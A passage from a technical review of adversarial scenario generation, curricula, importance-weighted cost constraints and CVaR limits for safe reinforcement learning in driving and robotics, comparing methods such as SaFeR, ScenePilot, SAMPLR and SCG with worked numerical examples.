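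When Cui and colleagues removed the solvability check, the solution rate on the Waymo scenes fell from 86.5% to 52.7%. Velocity divergence rose only from 0.161 to 0.187, and acceleration divergence only from 0.499 to 0.501. Many attacks became harder to survive while looking about as human as before, so a realism score can't replace a solvability check.

They also varied the number of tokens the adversary could choose from. Increasing this number has the opposite effect to increasing $\beta$, and the limit is a hard cut-off instead of a penalty.

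| Tokens allowed | Collisions with recorded path | Solution rate | Velocity divergence | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 | 0.471 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 | 0.796 |

With ten tokens, the adversary is too weak to cause many conflicts. Raising the number from 20 to 50 increases the collision rate by only three percentage points but triples the velocity divergence. The useful range is narrow, and a different traffic model would probably need a different number of tokens.

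A limit on single moves also only weakly constrains the whole path. If each move is five times less likely than a typical driver's choice, a sequence of ten such moves is almost ten million times less likely than ten typical choices. The velocity and acceleration measures could miss this because they compare overall distributions, not sequences. Cui and colleagues built SaFeR for testing and did not retrain a driving policy on its scenes, so its effect on caution is unknown.

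### ScenePilot: solvable scenes that defeat the current policy

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) replaces FREA's region, partly because that region depends on the drivers who produced its data. The method instead computes solvability from a formula for braking and steering limits, and looks for scenes just inside those limits where the current policy still crashes.

The adversary solves a constrained problem of its own:

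$$\max \; J_\phi \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_\sigma\ge\varepsilon .$$

Here $J_\phi$ is the driving policy's total risk over an episode, as estimated by a small network learned during training. $J_\sigma$ is the total of a score $\sigma$ that is negative when, under the assumed limits, neither braking nor steering could prevent a crash. Ruan and colleagues derive $\sigma$ from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance rules, but remove the reaction time and assume maximum braking. In practice, they enforce the constraint on $\sigma$ at every step. When $\sigma$ falls below $\varepsilon$, or is about to, the adversary's update ignores risk and only raises $\sigma$.

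The threshold $\varepsilon$ controls how much room the policy's car has. As Ruan and colleagues raised it during training, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 37.6% for thresholds between 0 and 0.1 to 7.0% between 0.3 and 0.35, and to zero at 0.35. A designer can therefore choose how hard the scenes are by setting $\varepsilon$.

ScenePilot doesn't report the rate of unsolvable scenes. A plot shows that it produces negative values of $\sigma$ in fewer frames than ChatScene, a competing generator, when the last 0.8 seconds before a crash are left out. A test of left turns across traffic provides better evidence. ScenePilot used one driving system to generate 100 scenes and replayed them with several others. Three relatively capable systems crashed in 11%, 15% and 16% of the scenes, so most of the scenes were solvable. ScenePilot's realism measure is physical, and its objective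 has no term for how likely people are to drive as they do in the scenes.

Ruan and colleagues also fine-tuned a driving policy separately for each of eight types of scenario and tested it on attacks along routes it had not trained on. The average collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2% after fine-tuning on ScenePilot's scenes and to 13.4% after fine-tuning on ChatScene's. ScenePilot's advantage came mostly from lane changes (12.5% against 55.0%) and left turns across traffic (7.5% against 40.0%). It did worse than ChatScene on both types of obstacle scenario.

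Much of these gains may come from extra caution. Ruan and colleagues note that long fine-tuning can teach the car to stay stopped. For each policy, they picked the saved version with the fewest collisions among those that completed more than 30% of the route. The overall driving score, which includes route completion, rose from 0.525 to 0.898, so the chosen policies can't have simply stayed still. But the test scenes were all attacks, so the results don't measure how much speed or progress the policies gave up in ordinary traffic.

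### Dangers missing from the data

The data model determines which dangers the adversary can find. If the attack score is a collision probability, the formula for $q$ can multiply a scenario's frequency by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 148 when $\beta=0.2$. A danger that has a one-in-a-million chance per episode under the data model would then appear at most once in about 6,700 episodes, and one that has zero probability would never appear.

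Very rare scenarios have little effect on whether a policy meets a limit on average cost. A scenario that occurs in reality once in a million episodes adds at most 0.000001 to the average number of collisions, which is a ten-thousandth of the driving budget of 0.01. The policy can crash every time it occurs and still meet the budget. Someone who cares about that crash needs a different constraint.

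The serious problem arises when a danger is common in use but rare in the recordings. Suppose the recordings come from a dry city and the car will also drive on ice. If skidding vehicles appear in 1% of its trips and the car hits half of them, these collisions add 0.005 to the average cost, which is half the budget. An adversary tied to the dry-weather data would give the policy almost no practice with skidding vehicles. Worst-case training over a broad set of road conditions would at least include ice.

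### How far to trust a solvability check

If a solvability check passes a scenario in which a crash is unavoidable, the adversary will use it, and the multiplier will rise for no benefit. If the check rejects a scenario in which the crash is avoidable, the policy will never practise the manoeuvre that could have avoided it.

Learned checks can have both problems. Chen and colleagues found that their region changed with the training settings, which they attribute to limited data. SaFeR's solution rate is not fully independent evidence, because the planner that tests the scenes also supplied some of the data for the value function.

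A formula avoids this dependence but needs physical assumptions. ScenePilot assumes the policy's car can brake at no more than 3 m/s², so it would need 37.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s (54 km/h). A modern car on dry asphalt can brake at around 8 m/s² and stop from that speed in about 14 metres. The formula may therefore exclude emergencies that hard braking would solve. It also assumes an instant reaction, which can make it include emergencies the car couldn't avoid, because the car travels 7.5 metres during a half-second delay at that speed.

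Solvability also depends on what the policy can observe. The policies in ScenePilot's main tests receive four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the forward speed, the turning speed, and whether there is a vehicle in front. They cannot detect a car approaching from the side. A driver with full knowledge of the scene might easily avoid that car, but a policy with these inputs can only do so by driving cautiously all the time. Training on such a scene therefore makes the policy over-conservative, even though the scene passes the solvability check.

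Designers who leave unsolvable scenes out of training should also lower the training budget. In the driving example, a policy that uses the full 0.01 on solvable training scenes would have a cost of about 0.011 on the road, where unavoidable collisions still happen. The training budget should therefore be about 0.009, and setting it requires an estimate of how often these collisions happen.

Even a perfect check does not solve the main difficulty with the budget. Aggressive cut-ins are plausible, and the balanced policy avoids a crash in nine out of ten of them, but an adversary that uses them too often still makes the policy too cautious.

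## The case for keeping the deployment mix in the training objective

An adversary that sends a cut-in in every tenth episode changes the average cost that the training algorithm measures, even when every cut-in is realistic and avoidable. Some researchers accept the extra cut-ins but object to the changed average, because the budget $d$ limits expected cost under the deployment mix $p$. They argue that a curriculum may change the order and frequency of scenarios, but the algorithm must still optimise reward and constrain cost as averages under $p$. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes biased data as the trade-off for a curriculum's benefits.

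### Curriculum-induced covariate shift

A curriculum can make the inputs a policy trains on differ from those it meets later. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) named this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, and showed that whether the shift is harmful depends on what the policy can observe.

Let $\tau$ be everything the policy has seen and done so far in an episode, and let $V(\pi\mid\tau,x)$ be its expected future reward if the scenario is $x$. The policy doesn't know $x$, so its expected future reward on the deployment mix is

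$$V_p(\pi\mid\tau)=\sum_x p(x\mid\tau)\,V(\pi\mid\tau,x),\qquad p(x\mid\tau)\;\propto\;p(x)\,P(\tau\mid x).$$

The posterior $p(x\mid\tau)$ is the probability of scenario $x$ given the observations $\tau$. If the observations identify the scenario, its posterior is 1 under the deployment mix $p$ and under any training mix that includes it, so changing the mix doesn't change the best action. If several scenarios remain possible, a training mix $q$ gives them different posterior probabilities than $p$ does, and the best action may change. Jiang and colleagues call the parameters that cause this irreducible uncertainty aleatoric.

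In the earlier case of a driver who drifts towards the line and may cut in, suppose braking early lowers reward by 0.05, and failing to brake lowers it by 0.50 if the driver cuts in. Braking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a cut-in is above 10%. Drifts become cut-ins 2% of the time on the road, but 30% of the time in the adversary's episodes. A policy that learns from the adversary's episodes will brake at every drift, and on the road it will give up 0.05 of reward each time to avoid an expected loss of 0.01.

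Jiang and colleagues use the example of black ice, which a driver can't see in advance. A curriculum that selects icy roads may teach a car to drive slowly in fair weather. The simplest remedy, which they call naive grounding, is to let the teacher choose everything except the hidden parameters and to draw those from $p$. But then the teacher can't give the car extra practice on ice.

### SAMPLR

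Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR) builds on the robust version of prioritized level replay (PLR), which trains the policy only on replayed levels. In a racing task with tiled tracks, SAMPLR lets the teacher select icy tracks and corrects the data that the policy learns from.

1. Prioritized replay picks a track with high estimated regret, and the car drives on it in the main simulator.
2. At each step, the algorithm copies the car's exact physical state into a second simulator and redraws the ice on all unvisited tiles from the posterior.
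3. The policy chooses an action, and the second simulator computes the reward and the next state.
4. The policy update uses this fictitious reward and next state in place of the real ones.

The main simulator determines which situations the car gets into. The policy learns what consequences to expect in those situations from the second simulator, where the consequences follow the deployment mix.

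In the racing experiment, each track has its own ice rate, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution with a mean of 6.25%. If the car has crossed 20 tiles and 4 had ice, the posterior is Beta(5, 31), with a mean of 13.9%. The policy should therefore become more careful as it encounters ice. If a curriculum instead drew ice rates uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected rate would be 50% at the start and still 22.7% after the same 20 tiles.

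Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy that acts optimally on the corrected data is also optimal for $p$ after every history that occurs in training. This holds because a policy can respond to each history separately, so changing how often histories occur doesn't change the best response to any of them. They also prove that if the teacher samples the levels with the highest regret and the policy is within $\epsilon$ of optimal on the corrected data from those levels, then it is within $\epsilon$ of optimal on every level that $p$ can produce, including rare ones. This bound compares decisions given what the policy could know at the time, so it doesn't guarantee a good result on a particular icy track.

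The method needs a simulator that can reset to any state, a training mix that covers the deployment mix, and knowledge of $p$ for the hidden parameters. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating $p$ from samples when it isn't known in advance.

### Fruit and black ice

Their first experiment isolates the shift. An agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors on the way, and eats either an apple or a banana in the last room. The apple is correct in 70% of levels, for a reward of 3, and the banana is correct in the rest, for a reward of 10. The agent can't tell which kind of level it is in, so it should always choose the banana, which averages a reward of 3.0 compared with 2.1 for the apple.

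A regret teacher disrupts this choice. If the agent always eats the banana, its regret is highest in apple levels, so the teacher selects those and the agent learns to eat apples. Regret is then highest in banana levels, and the teacher switches back. In the experiment, prioritized replay produced these swings and had the lowest returns. Random sampling kept the right proportions but rarely taught the agent to get through the rooms, and its average return levelled off at about 1.0. Naive grounding fixed the share of apple levels at 70% while the teacher chose the rooms, and it solved more complex layouts than either of the other methods. SAMPLR is equivalent to naive grounding here because the hidden parameter affects only the final reward.

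The second experiment used the icy racing tracks. Tiles with ice have no friction, so the car can't brake or accelerate on them. The table gives average returns on Formula One tracks that the policies had not trained on, with standard errors over ten training runs.

| Ice in the test | Random sampling | Prioritized replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment mix | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
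| 20% of tiles | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

SAMPLR trained the car on more ice than naive grounding did, and the extra practice did not hurt performance on the deployment mix. It helped a good deal on very icy tracks, though only about one track in 2,100 in the mix has an ice rate above 40%.

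Prioritized replay did worst on the deployment mix, as the theory predicts, but it shifted training in the opposite direction from the fair-weather example, giving the car too little ice. Jiang and colleagues think this is because returns are higher on ice-free tracks and regret grows with returns. So the experiment is good evidence that an uncorrected shift lowers performance on $p$, but it doesn't show a curriculum making a policy too cautious.

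### From reward to cost

Jiang and colleagues don't include a cost budget in their proofs or experiments, so extending their argument to one is an inference. The extension is easy if the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ stays fixed, because reward minus $\lambda$ times cost is then just another reward. SAMPLR could take both reward and cost from the second simulator, and the first proof would still hold.

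Setting $\lambda$ is harder, because the budget applies to an average over all histories. SAMPLR corrects the consequences after each history but not how often each history occurs, so the average cost in its training data is still a biased estimate of the average cost on $p$. Robust prioritized replay also runs episodes on new levels only to score them, and these made up about half of the episodes in the racing experiment. If those levels come from $p$, their average cost is an unbiased estimate, and the algorithm could use it to update $\lambda$ without running extra episodes.

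A budget also makes covariate shift harmful in cases where it would otherwise be harmless, because the budget covers all scenarios jointly and their frequencies therefore affect the best behaviour in each. Suppose the invented car could recognise every cut-in from the start. On the deployment mix, it should drive like the assertive policy in routine traffic and like the balanced policy in cut-ins, at an average cost of 0.00486. If cut-ins make up 10% of training episodes and unavoidable collisions 0.1%, the same behaviour has an average cost of 0.0128, over the budget of 0.01. The car would then have to drive like the timid policy in about 35% of cut-ins.

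### The reweighted constraint

An algorithm can train on $q$ and still apply the budget to $p$ if it gives each episode the right weight. For any training mix that covers the deployment mix,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[V_c^\pi(x)\big]=\sum_x p(x)\,V_c^\pi(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,V_c^\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,V_c^\pi(x)\right].$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $q(x)$. The constraint on training episodes is therefore

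$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,V_c^\pi(x)\right]\le d .$$

In the Lagrangian update, the measured cost becomes $\hat J_C=\frac1n\sum_i \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i$, where $C_i$ is the total cost of episode $i$, and $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities of its scenario $x_i$ under the deployment mix and the adversary's mix. The algorithm must also apply these weights to the cost when it updates the policy, or it will still optimize the policy for costs under the adversary's mix.

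Cut-ins make up 10% of the invented training episodes and have a weight of 0.19. Unavoidable collisions make up 0.1% and have a weight of 1. Routine driving makes up the rest and has a weight of about 1.09.

| Policy | Average cost in training episodes | Average cost after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 0.0528 | 0.01246 |
| Balanced | 0.0128 | 0.00486 |
| Timid | 0.0039 | 0.00236 |

With the weights, the timid and balanced policies both meet the budget, but the assertive policy still exceeds it, as it does on the road.

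This is an old technique called importance sampling. *FIRE* (2022) applies it to edge computing, where a network operator has to decide where to run services and place backups in case a server fails. During training, it simulates failures more often than they happen and weights each transition by the ratio of its true probability to its simulated one. If servers fail with probability 0.001 and the simulator uses 0.1, a failure gets a weight of 0.01 and an uneventful step gets 1.11. This is meant to give the policy enough failures to learn from while still optimizing it for the true failure rate. The same weights can be applied to a cost budget without new mathematics.

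The equation has two conditions, and driving adversaries can easily break both.

The first condition is coverage, which means that every scenario that occurs in use and can incur a cost must have some probability in training. CAT always chooses the most threatening of its 32 proposed paths, so the others have probability zero and no weight can recover their cost. A filter that removes unsolvable scenes also breaks this condition, so the designers would still have to lower the training budget to allow for unavoidable collisions. Mixing in ordinary episodes restores coverage. If half of the training episodes come from the deployment distribution $p$, then the training distribution $q(x)$ is at least $p(x)/2$ and no weight exceeds 2.

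The second condition is that the designers know $p$, or at least its ratio to $q$. For a few scenario classes, a table of frequencies is enough. If an adversary steers another car throughout an episode, the designers need the probability of each of its moves under normal driving, and the weight for the episode is the product of the ratios for each move. If every ratio is 0.9, the weight after 80 moves is about 0.0002. Small errors in the model of normal driving compound in the same way.

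*Reinforcement Learning with Partially Known World Dynamics* (2013) recommends dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of samples, and reports that this works much better in practice. This version needs $p$ only up to a constant factor. The estimates also work when samples come from different distributions, so they suit an adversary that changes its mix every round, provided the training code records the probabilities it used.

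### Safety-Prioritizing Curricula

A curriculum doesn't need weights if it ends at the deployment mix. Koprulu and colleagues developed Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), a method of this kind for constrained reinforcement learning. SCG starts with scenarios in which the agent incurs little cost, so it runs in the opposite direction to an adversarial curriculum.

Their measure of safety during training, constraint-violation regret, is

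$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\max\!\Big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_l}\big[V_c^{\pi_l}(x)\big]-d\Big),$$

where $q_l$ and $\pi_l$ are the training mix and the policy at episode $l$. An adversary that seeks out high-cost scenarios would drive this sum up deliberately. That may be acceptable in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody, but a physical robot that learns by trial and error needs protection from the start. Turchetta (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, protected the learner differently, with a teacher that chooses controllers to rescue it from dangerous situations. SCG never intervenes during an episode and changes only the scenario.

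In Koprulu and colleagues' tasks, a scenario consists of a goal's position and tolerance, which is how close the agent must get to the goal. SCG selects scenarios in three phases.

1. It looks for safe scenarios. It keeps those whose cost is at or below the median of a stored set and samples new ones around them, until the median cost falls to a threshold $\tilde d$.
2. It looks for scenarios with high reward in the same way, until the median reward reaches a threshold $\zeta$.
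3. It moves towards the target mix, using only scenarios where the agent is both safe and successful.

In the last phase, each new training mix solves

$$\min_q\; W_2(q,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad W_2(q,q_+)\le\epsilon,$$

$$V_r^\pi(x)\ge\zeta\;\text{ and }\;V_c^\pi(x)\le\tilde d\quad\text{for every scenario } x \text{ with } q(x)>0 .$$

Here $q_+$ is the mix of recent successful scenarios. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a small $\epsilon$ shifts the goals towards their final positions in short steps. The cost condition matters because the straight route may run through a hazard. CURROT, the earlier method that SCG extends, has only the reward condition, and in the maze task it placed goals inside the hazardous area. An agent with such a goal must either enter the hazard and incur cost or fail to reach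 the goal. SCG moved the goals around the hazard.

Koprulu and colleagues compared SCG with eight alternatives. Five were existing curricula, including CURROT and prioritized level replay. Two were modified versions of CURROT, one of which replaced the reward condition with a cost condition, while the other subtracted cost from reward. The eighth trained directly on the target mix. The three main tasks were a simple two-dimensional maze, a car that drives to a goal using laser range readings, and an agent that pushes a box to a goal. All methods trained with PPO-Lagrangian, which combines a standard policy-learning algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier, under a cost limit of zero.

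SCG reached a median cost of zero and the highest median success rate in all three tasks, over ten training runs in the maze and five in each of the other two. It also had the lowest constraint-violation regret among the methods that matched it on both measures in a task. CURROT reached 100% success in the maze, but with more violations during training than SCG, and it fell behind in the other two tasks. Prioritized level replay and three other curricula did poorly, though Koprulu and colleagues note that replay assumes a discrete set of levels and is poorly suited to the continuous goal positions in these tasks.

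Training directly on the target mix $p$ was unreliable, even though it always applied the cost limit to the right distribution. In the box task, three other constrained algorithms trained this way also had many violations and failed to learn a good policy in several runs. The evidence therefore supports changing the order of scenarios, and requiring training to always sample from $p$ would give up the benefit of doing so.

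When SCG skipped the early phases and started with the third in the box task, it had the most violations of any variant and a lower success rate. When it skipped only the search for safe scenarios, some runs ended with unsafe policies. Protection during training applies only to the scenarios the agent has reached so far. In the maze, SCG's violations measured on the target mix took longer to level off than those of any other method.

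A curriculum can also change the budget instead of the scenarios. In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025) draw tasks at random and begin with a loose cost limit. At each step, they set the limit as close to the final one as they can while the current policy still performs adequately. The limit applies to each episode rather than to the average across episodes, and the agent earns no reward in an episode that exceeds it. A strict limit at the start could therefore leave the agent with no reward to learn from.

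### What the zero limit leaves untested

The SCG results are weak evidence about how much the deployment mix matters for the budget, because their cost limit is zero. Cost can't be negative, so its average is zero only if it is zero in every scenario that can occur. A policy that meets a zero limit on one mix therefore meets it on any other mix of the same scenarios. The proportions matter only when the limit is positive and the policy has to allocate the allowed cost among scenarios.

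The agents in Koprulu and colleagues' experiments also observe the scenario, which removes the uncertainty that makes covariate shift harmful for reward. The experiments use small navigation tasks with a target mix that the researchers specified themselves. In traffic, both the scenario and the mix would be uncertain. SAMPLR's racing tests have hidden conditions but no cost, so neither set of experiments covers a driving policy with a positive budget, which would face both hidden conditions and costs.

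A recent result suggests that uncorrected oversampling is sometimes harmless. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot more often on terrain where a learned model predicted high future safety cost, and used no weights to correct for this. They tested it on three mixes of terrain, one uniform and two progressively harder. Compared with a curriculum based on learning progress, the success rate rose by 0.16 percentage points on the uniform mix, 1.38 on the harder mix and 0.50 on the hardest. These gains are small relative to the variation between the six training runs, but the extra hard terrain did no visible damage on the uniform mix. On the physical robot, lower-leg collisions fell by 63% over three matched training runs.

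This robot had no cost budget. The predicted cost affected only which terrain it trained on, and its reward contained fixed penalties for falls and collisions. It had no multiplier that could rise in response to the training terrain being harder than the test terrain, so the experiment can't show whether a budgeted policy would need the weights.

### Estimated and changing mixes

A reweighted constraint is only as accurate as the estimate of $p$. With the earlier estimate of 1.9% for cut-ins and a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, the balanced policy's estimated cost is 0.0049, with a standard error of about 0.0004. The assertive policy's estimated cost is 0.0125, with a standard error of 0.002. An error in the estimated mix therefore affects the cost estimate more for the policy that handles cut-ins badly.

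Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, derive upper and lower bounds on the probability that a policy violates a safety constraint. They say such bounds can be loose partly because training and deployment states may differ. Their own guarantee assumes that, from each starting state, the episodes in training are representative of those in deployment. This assumption fails if, for example, other drivers change their behaviour after a car goes on sale, and nothing in the training data would reveal the change.

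If the mix changes in a known way, designers who have kept the average cost for each scenario class can recompute the total without running the simulator again. The balanced policy's limit of about 7% cut-ins came from such a calculation. This works only for classes already in the table, and only while behaviour within each class stays the same. Worst-case training over a small set of mixes offers some protection against unmeasured changes.

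### Rare dangers

Sampling directly from the deployment mix $p$ makes a rare danger hard to learn from and its probability hard to estimate. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) therefore changes the simulator's transition probabilities and corrects for the change with importance weights. The reweighted constraint uses the same approach in training, so the objective can keep $p$ without waiting for accidents to happen at their natural rate.

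The weights also restore each danger to the importance it has in deployment. If a type of crash can occur once in 100,000 trips and the adversary stages it in 5% of training episodes, each crash in training counts as one five-thousandth of a crash. The policy therefore gets plenty of practice with the danger but has almost no incentive to learn to avoid it. SAMPLR gives the histories from rare scenarios full weight, which is probably why it did better than naive grounding on very icy tracks, but its updates still assume the posterior odds of the deployment mix. A policy that follows those odds will accept a terrible outcome if it is rare enough and avoiding it would sacrifice enough reward.

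## The case for constraining the worst share of outcomes

A policy can meet a budget on average cost even if a few of its episodes go far over it. Tetteh and Fleming point out this weakness, as does *BCPPO* (2026).

Some researchers therefore put the limit on the worst outcomes, using conditional value at risk (CVaR). To compute it for a share $\alpha$, rank the outcomes from costliest to cheapest, take the first $\alpha$ share, and average them. For a random cost $Z$ with quantile function $F_Z^{-1}$,

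$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac1\alpha\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, it approaches the highest cost that can occur. A designer who finds the average too lenient and the worst case too strict can choose a value in between. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar compromise in robust reinforcement learning, where some methods replace the single worst transition rule with a quantile subset of the uncertainty set.

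### A worst case over nearby mixes

CVaR is also a worst case over scenario mixes, with a cap on how far the mix can move. Suppose an adversary may choose any mix $q$ in which no scenario is more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as in the deployment mix $p$. The highest average cost it can produce is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_q\Big\{\sum_x q(x)\,V_c^\pi(x)\;:\;0\le q(x)\le \tfrac{p(x)}{\alpha},\;\sum_x q(x)=1\Big\}.$$

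The adversary's best strategy is to raise the probability of the highest-cost scenario to its cap, then do the same for the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. All the probability is then on exactly the worst $\alpha$ share of $p$, so the average cost is the CVaR.

In the driving example, $\alpha=2\%$ lets each class become up to 50 times as common. Unavoidable collisions rise from 0.1% to 5% of episodes, cut-ins rise from 1.9% to 95%, and routine driving disappears. The balanced policy's average cost on that mix is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145.

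This gives a weaker version of the guarantee from worst-case training. If a policy's CVaR is at most $d$, its average cost stays within the budget on every mix that respects the cap. With $d=0.01$, the balanced policy meets this condition for any $\alpha$ down to about 36%, so it stays within budget even if all hazards become 2.8 times as common at once. The timid policy meets it down to about 15%, which allows hazards to become 6.6 times as common. The assertive policy doesn't meet it at any $\alpha$, because it is already over budget on the deployment mix.

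### Episodes and scenarios

The worst $\alpha$ share can refer to single episodes or to scenarios, and papers often don't distinguish the two. The episode version ranks the costs of individual runs, including the effect of randomness. The scenario version first averages over the randomness within each scenario, then ranks the expected costs $V_c^\pi(x)$. The cap on $q$ in the formula above applies to scenarios, so the 0.145 belongs to the scenario version.

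Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. Collisions occur in 0.486% of the balanced policy's episodes, so the worst 2% of episodes include all of them, and the average cost in that 2% is 0.00486/0.02 = 0.243. This is higher than the scenario figure because the worst 2% of episodes exclude most of the cut-ins that ended safely and include the few collisions in routine driving.

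| Worst share $\alpha$ | Scenarios: assertive | Scenarios: balanced | Scenarios: timid | Episodes: assertive | Episodes: balanced | Episodes: timid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.107 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.125 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| 2% | 0.525 | 0.145 | 0.069 | 0.623 | 0.243 | 0.118 |
| 0.5% | 0.600 | 0.280 | 0.216 | 1 | 0.972 | 0.472 |
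| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $\alpha=0.1\%$ over scenarios, only unavoidable collisions remain in the tail, so every policy scores 1. The constraint then doesn't separate careful policies from reckless ones, which is the same failure as in worst-case training. Filtering out unsolvable scenarios would restore the difference.

The episode version has a less obvious weakness. When collisions are rarer than $\alpha$, the worst share contains every collision, so its average is the expected cost divided by $\alpha$, and the CVaR constraint adds nothing to an ordinary budget. For example, limiting the average over the worst 2% of episodes to 0.5 is the same as limiting the average over all episodes to 0.01. When collisions are more common than $\alpha$, the score stays at 1 until the collision rate falls below $\alpha$.

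Recording the severity of each crash doesn't fix this by itself. Suppose one policy has a crash of severity 1 in 1% of trips, and another has a crash of severity 10 in 0.1%. Both have an average cost of 0.01 over all trips and 0.5 over the worst 2%. Their tail averages differ only when $\alpha$ is below 1%, the first policy's crash rate. At $\alpha = 0.1\%$, they are 1 and 10.

An episode-level constraint therefore works best when many episodes incur some cost. The robot in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) incurs a cost whenever it comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, which is larger than the distance that counts as a collision. Near misses then fill the tail of the cost distribution, and the policy can learn from them without crashing.

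A related approach limits a quantile, called the value at risk, instead of the average beyond it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a limit. For a cost that is either 0 or 1, this is again the ordinary budget. For graded costs, this bound, unlike CVaR, does not depend on how far the bad episodes exceed the limit.

### Training on the tail

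Ranking every possible outcome isn't practical during training. Most methods use a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev, which replaces the ranking with a minimisation:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\nu$ is the cost at which the tail begins. For the balanced policy at $\alpha=2\%$ over scenarios, $\nu=0.10$ works. Only the unavoidable collisions cost more than that, by 0.90 each, so the formula gives 0.10 + 0.001 × 0.90/0.02 = 0.145.

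Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) built a Lagrangian algorithm on this formula in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, with a limit $\beta$ on the CVaR of an episode's cost. They label a tail by its confidence level, so their 0.95 is an $\alpha$ of 5% here. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The current policy runs a batch of episodes.
2. The algorithm raises $\nu$ if more than an $\alpha$ share of the episodes cost at least $\nu$, and lowers it if fewer do.
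3. It updates the policy. The main objective uses all episodes. The constraint uses only those above $\nu$, each weighted by $\lambda/\alpha$ times its excess.
4. It raises the multiplier $\lambda$ if the estimated CVaR exceeds $\beta$, and lowers it otherwise.

The step sizes make $\nu$ adapt fastest and $\lambda$ slowest, so the slower quantities stay nearly fixed while each faster one adapts. Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum in a finite problem, assuming that some policy keeps the tail strictly below the limit. In the driving example at $\alpha=0.1\%$, no policy could do so for any limit below 1. The algorithm doubles the cap on $\lambda$ whenever $\lambda$ settles at it, so in this example it would presumably keep doubling the cap indefinitely.

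A tail constraint also changes what information the policy needs. With a budget on the average, every unit of cost carries the same penalty $\lambda$. With a tail constraint, there is no penalty until the episode's total cost reaches $\nu$, and each unit beyond that carries a penalty of $\lambda/\alpha$, or $20\lambda$ for a 5% tail. The policy should therefore act differently depending on how much of $\nu$ it has already used. Chow and colleagues add the remaining allowance to the state in a second group of algorithms, which learn a value function instead of waiting for whole episodes to finish.

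### Critics that predict a distribution

A single episode's total cost is a noisy basis for judging the individual actions in it. Many newer methods train a network, called a critic, to predict the whole distribution of future cost from the current state and action.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, call their version Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic. At $\alpha=1$ it reduces to SAC-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that constrains the average. Their simpler critic predicts a mean $Q$ and a variance $V$ and assumes a normal distribution, which gives

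$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = Q+\frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\sqrt{V},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Safety costs are seldom normal. A policy with zero cost in 90% of episodes and a cost of 100 in the rest has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. The formula puts its worst 10% at about 63, when the true figure is 100. Yang and colleagues warn that the normal critic may underestimate cost. Their alternative learns the quantiles directly, which makes the policy more conservative but works better when costs aren't normal.

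The cost distribution in these critics differs slightly from the one that defines episode-level CVaR. Yang and colleagues apply the limit to the discounted future cost from each state and action that the policy reaches. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* instead constrains the undiscounted cost of the episode and uses the discounted prediction only to aid learning. According to Tetteh and Fleming, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) adjusts its multiplier using the CVaR of episode costs, but its main results report only the mean cost, so they don't show whether the tail met the limit.

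### Finding enough bad episodes

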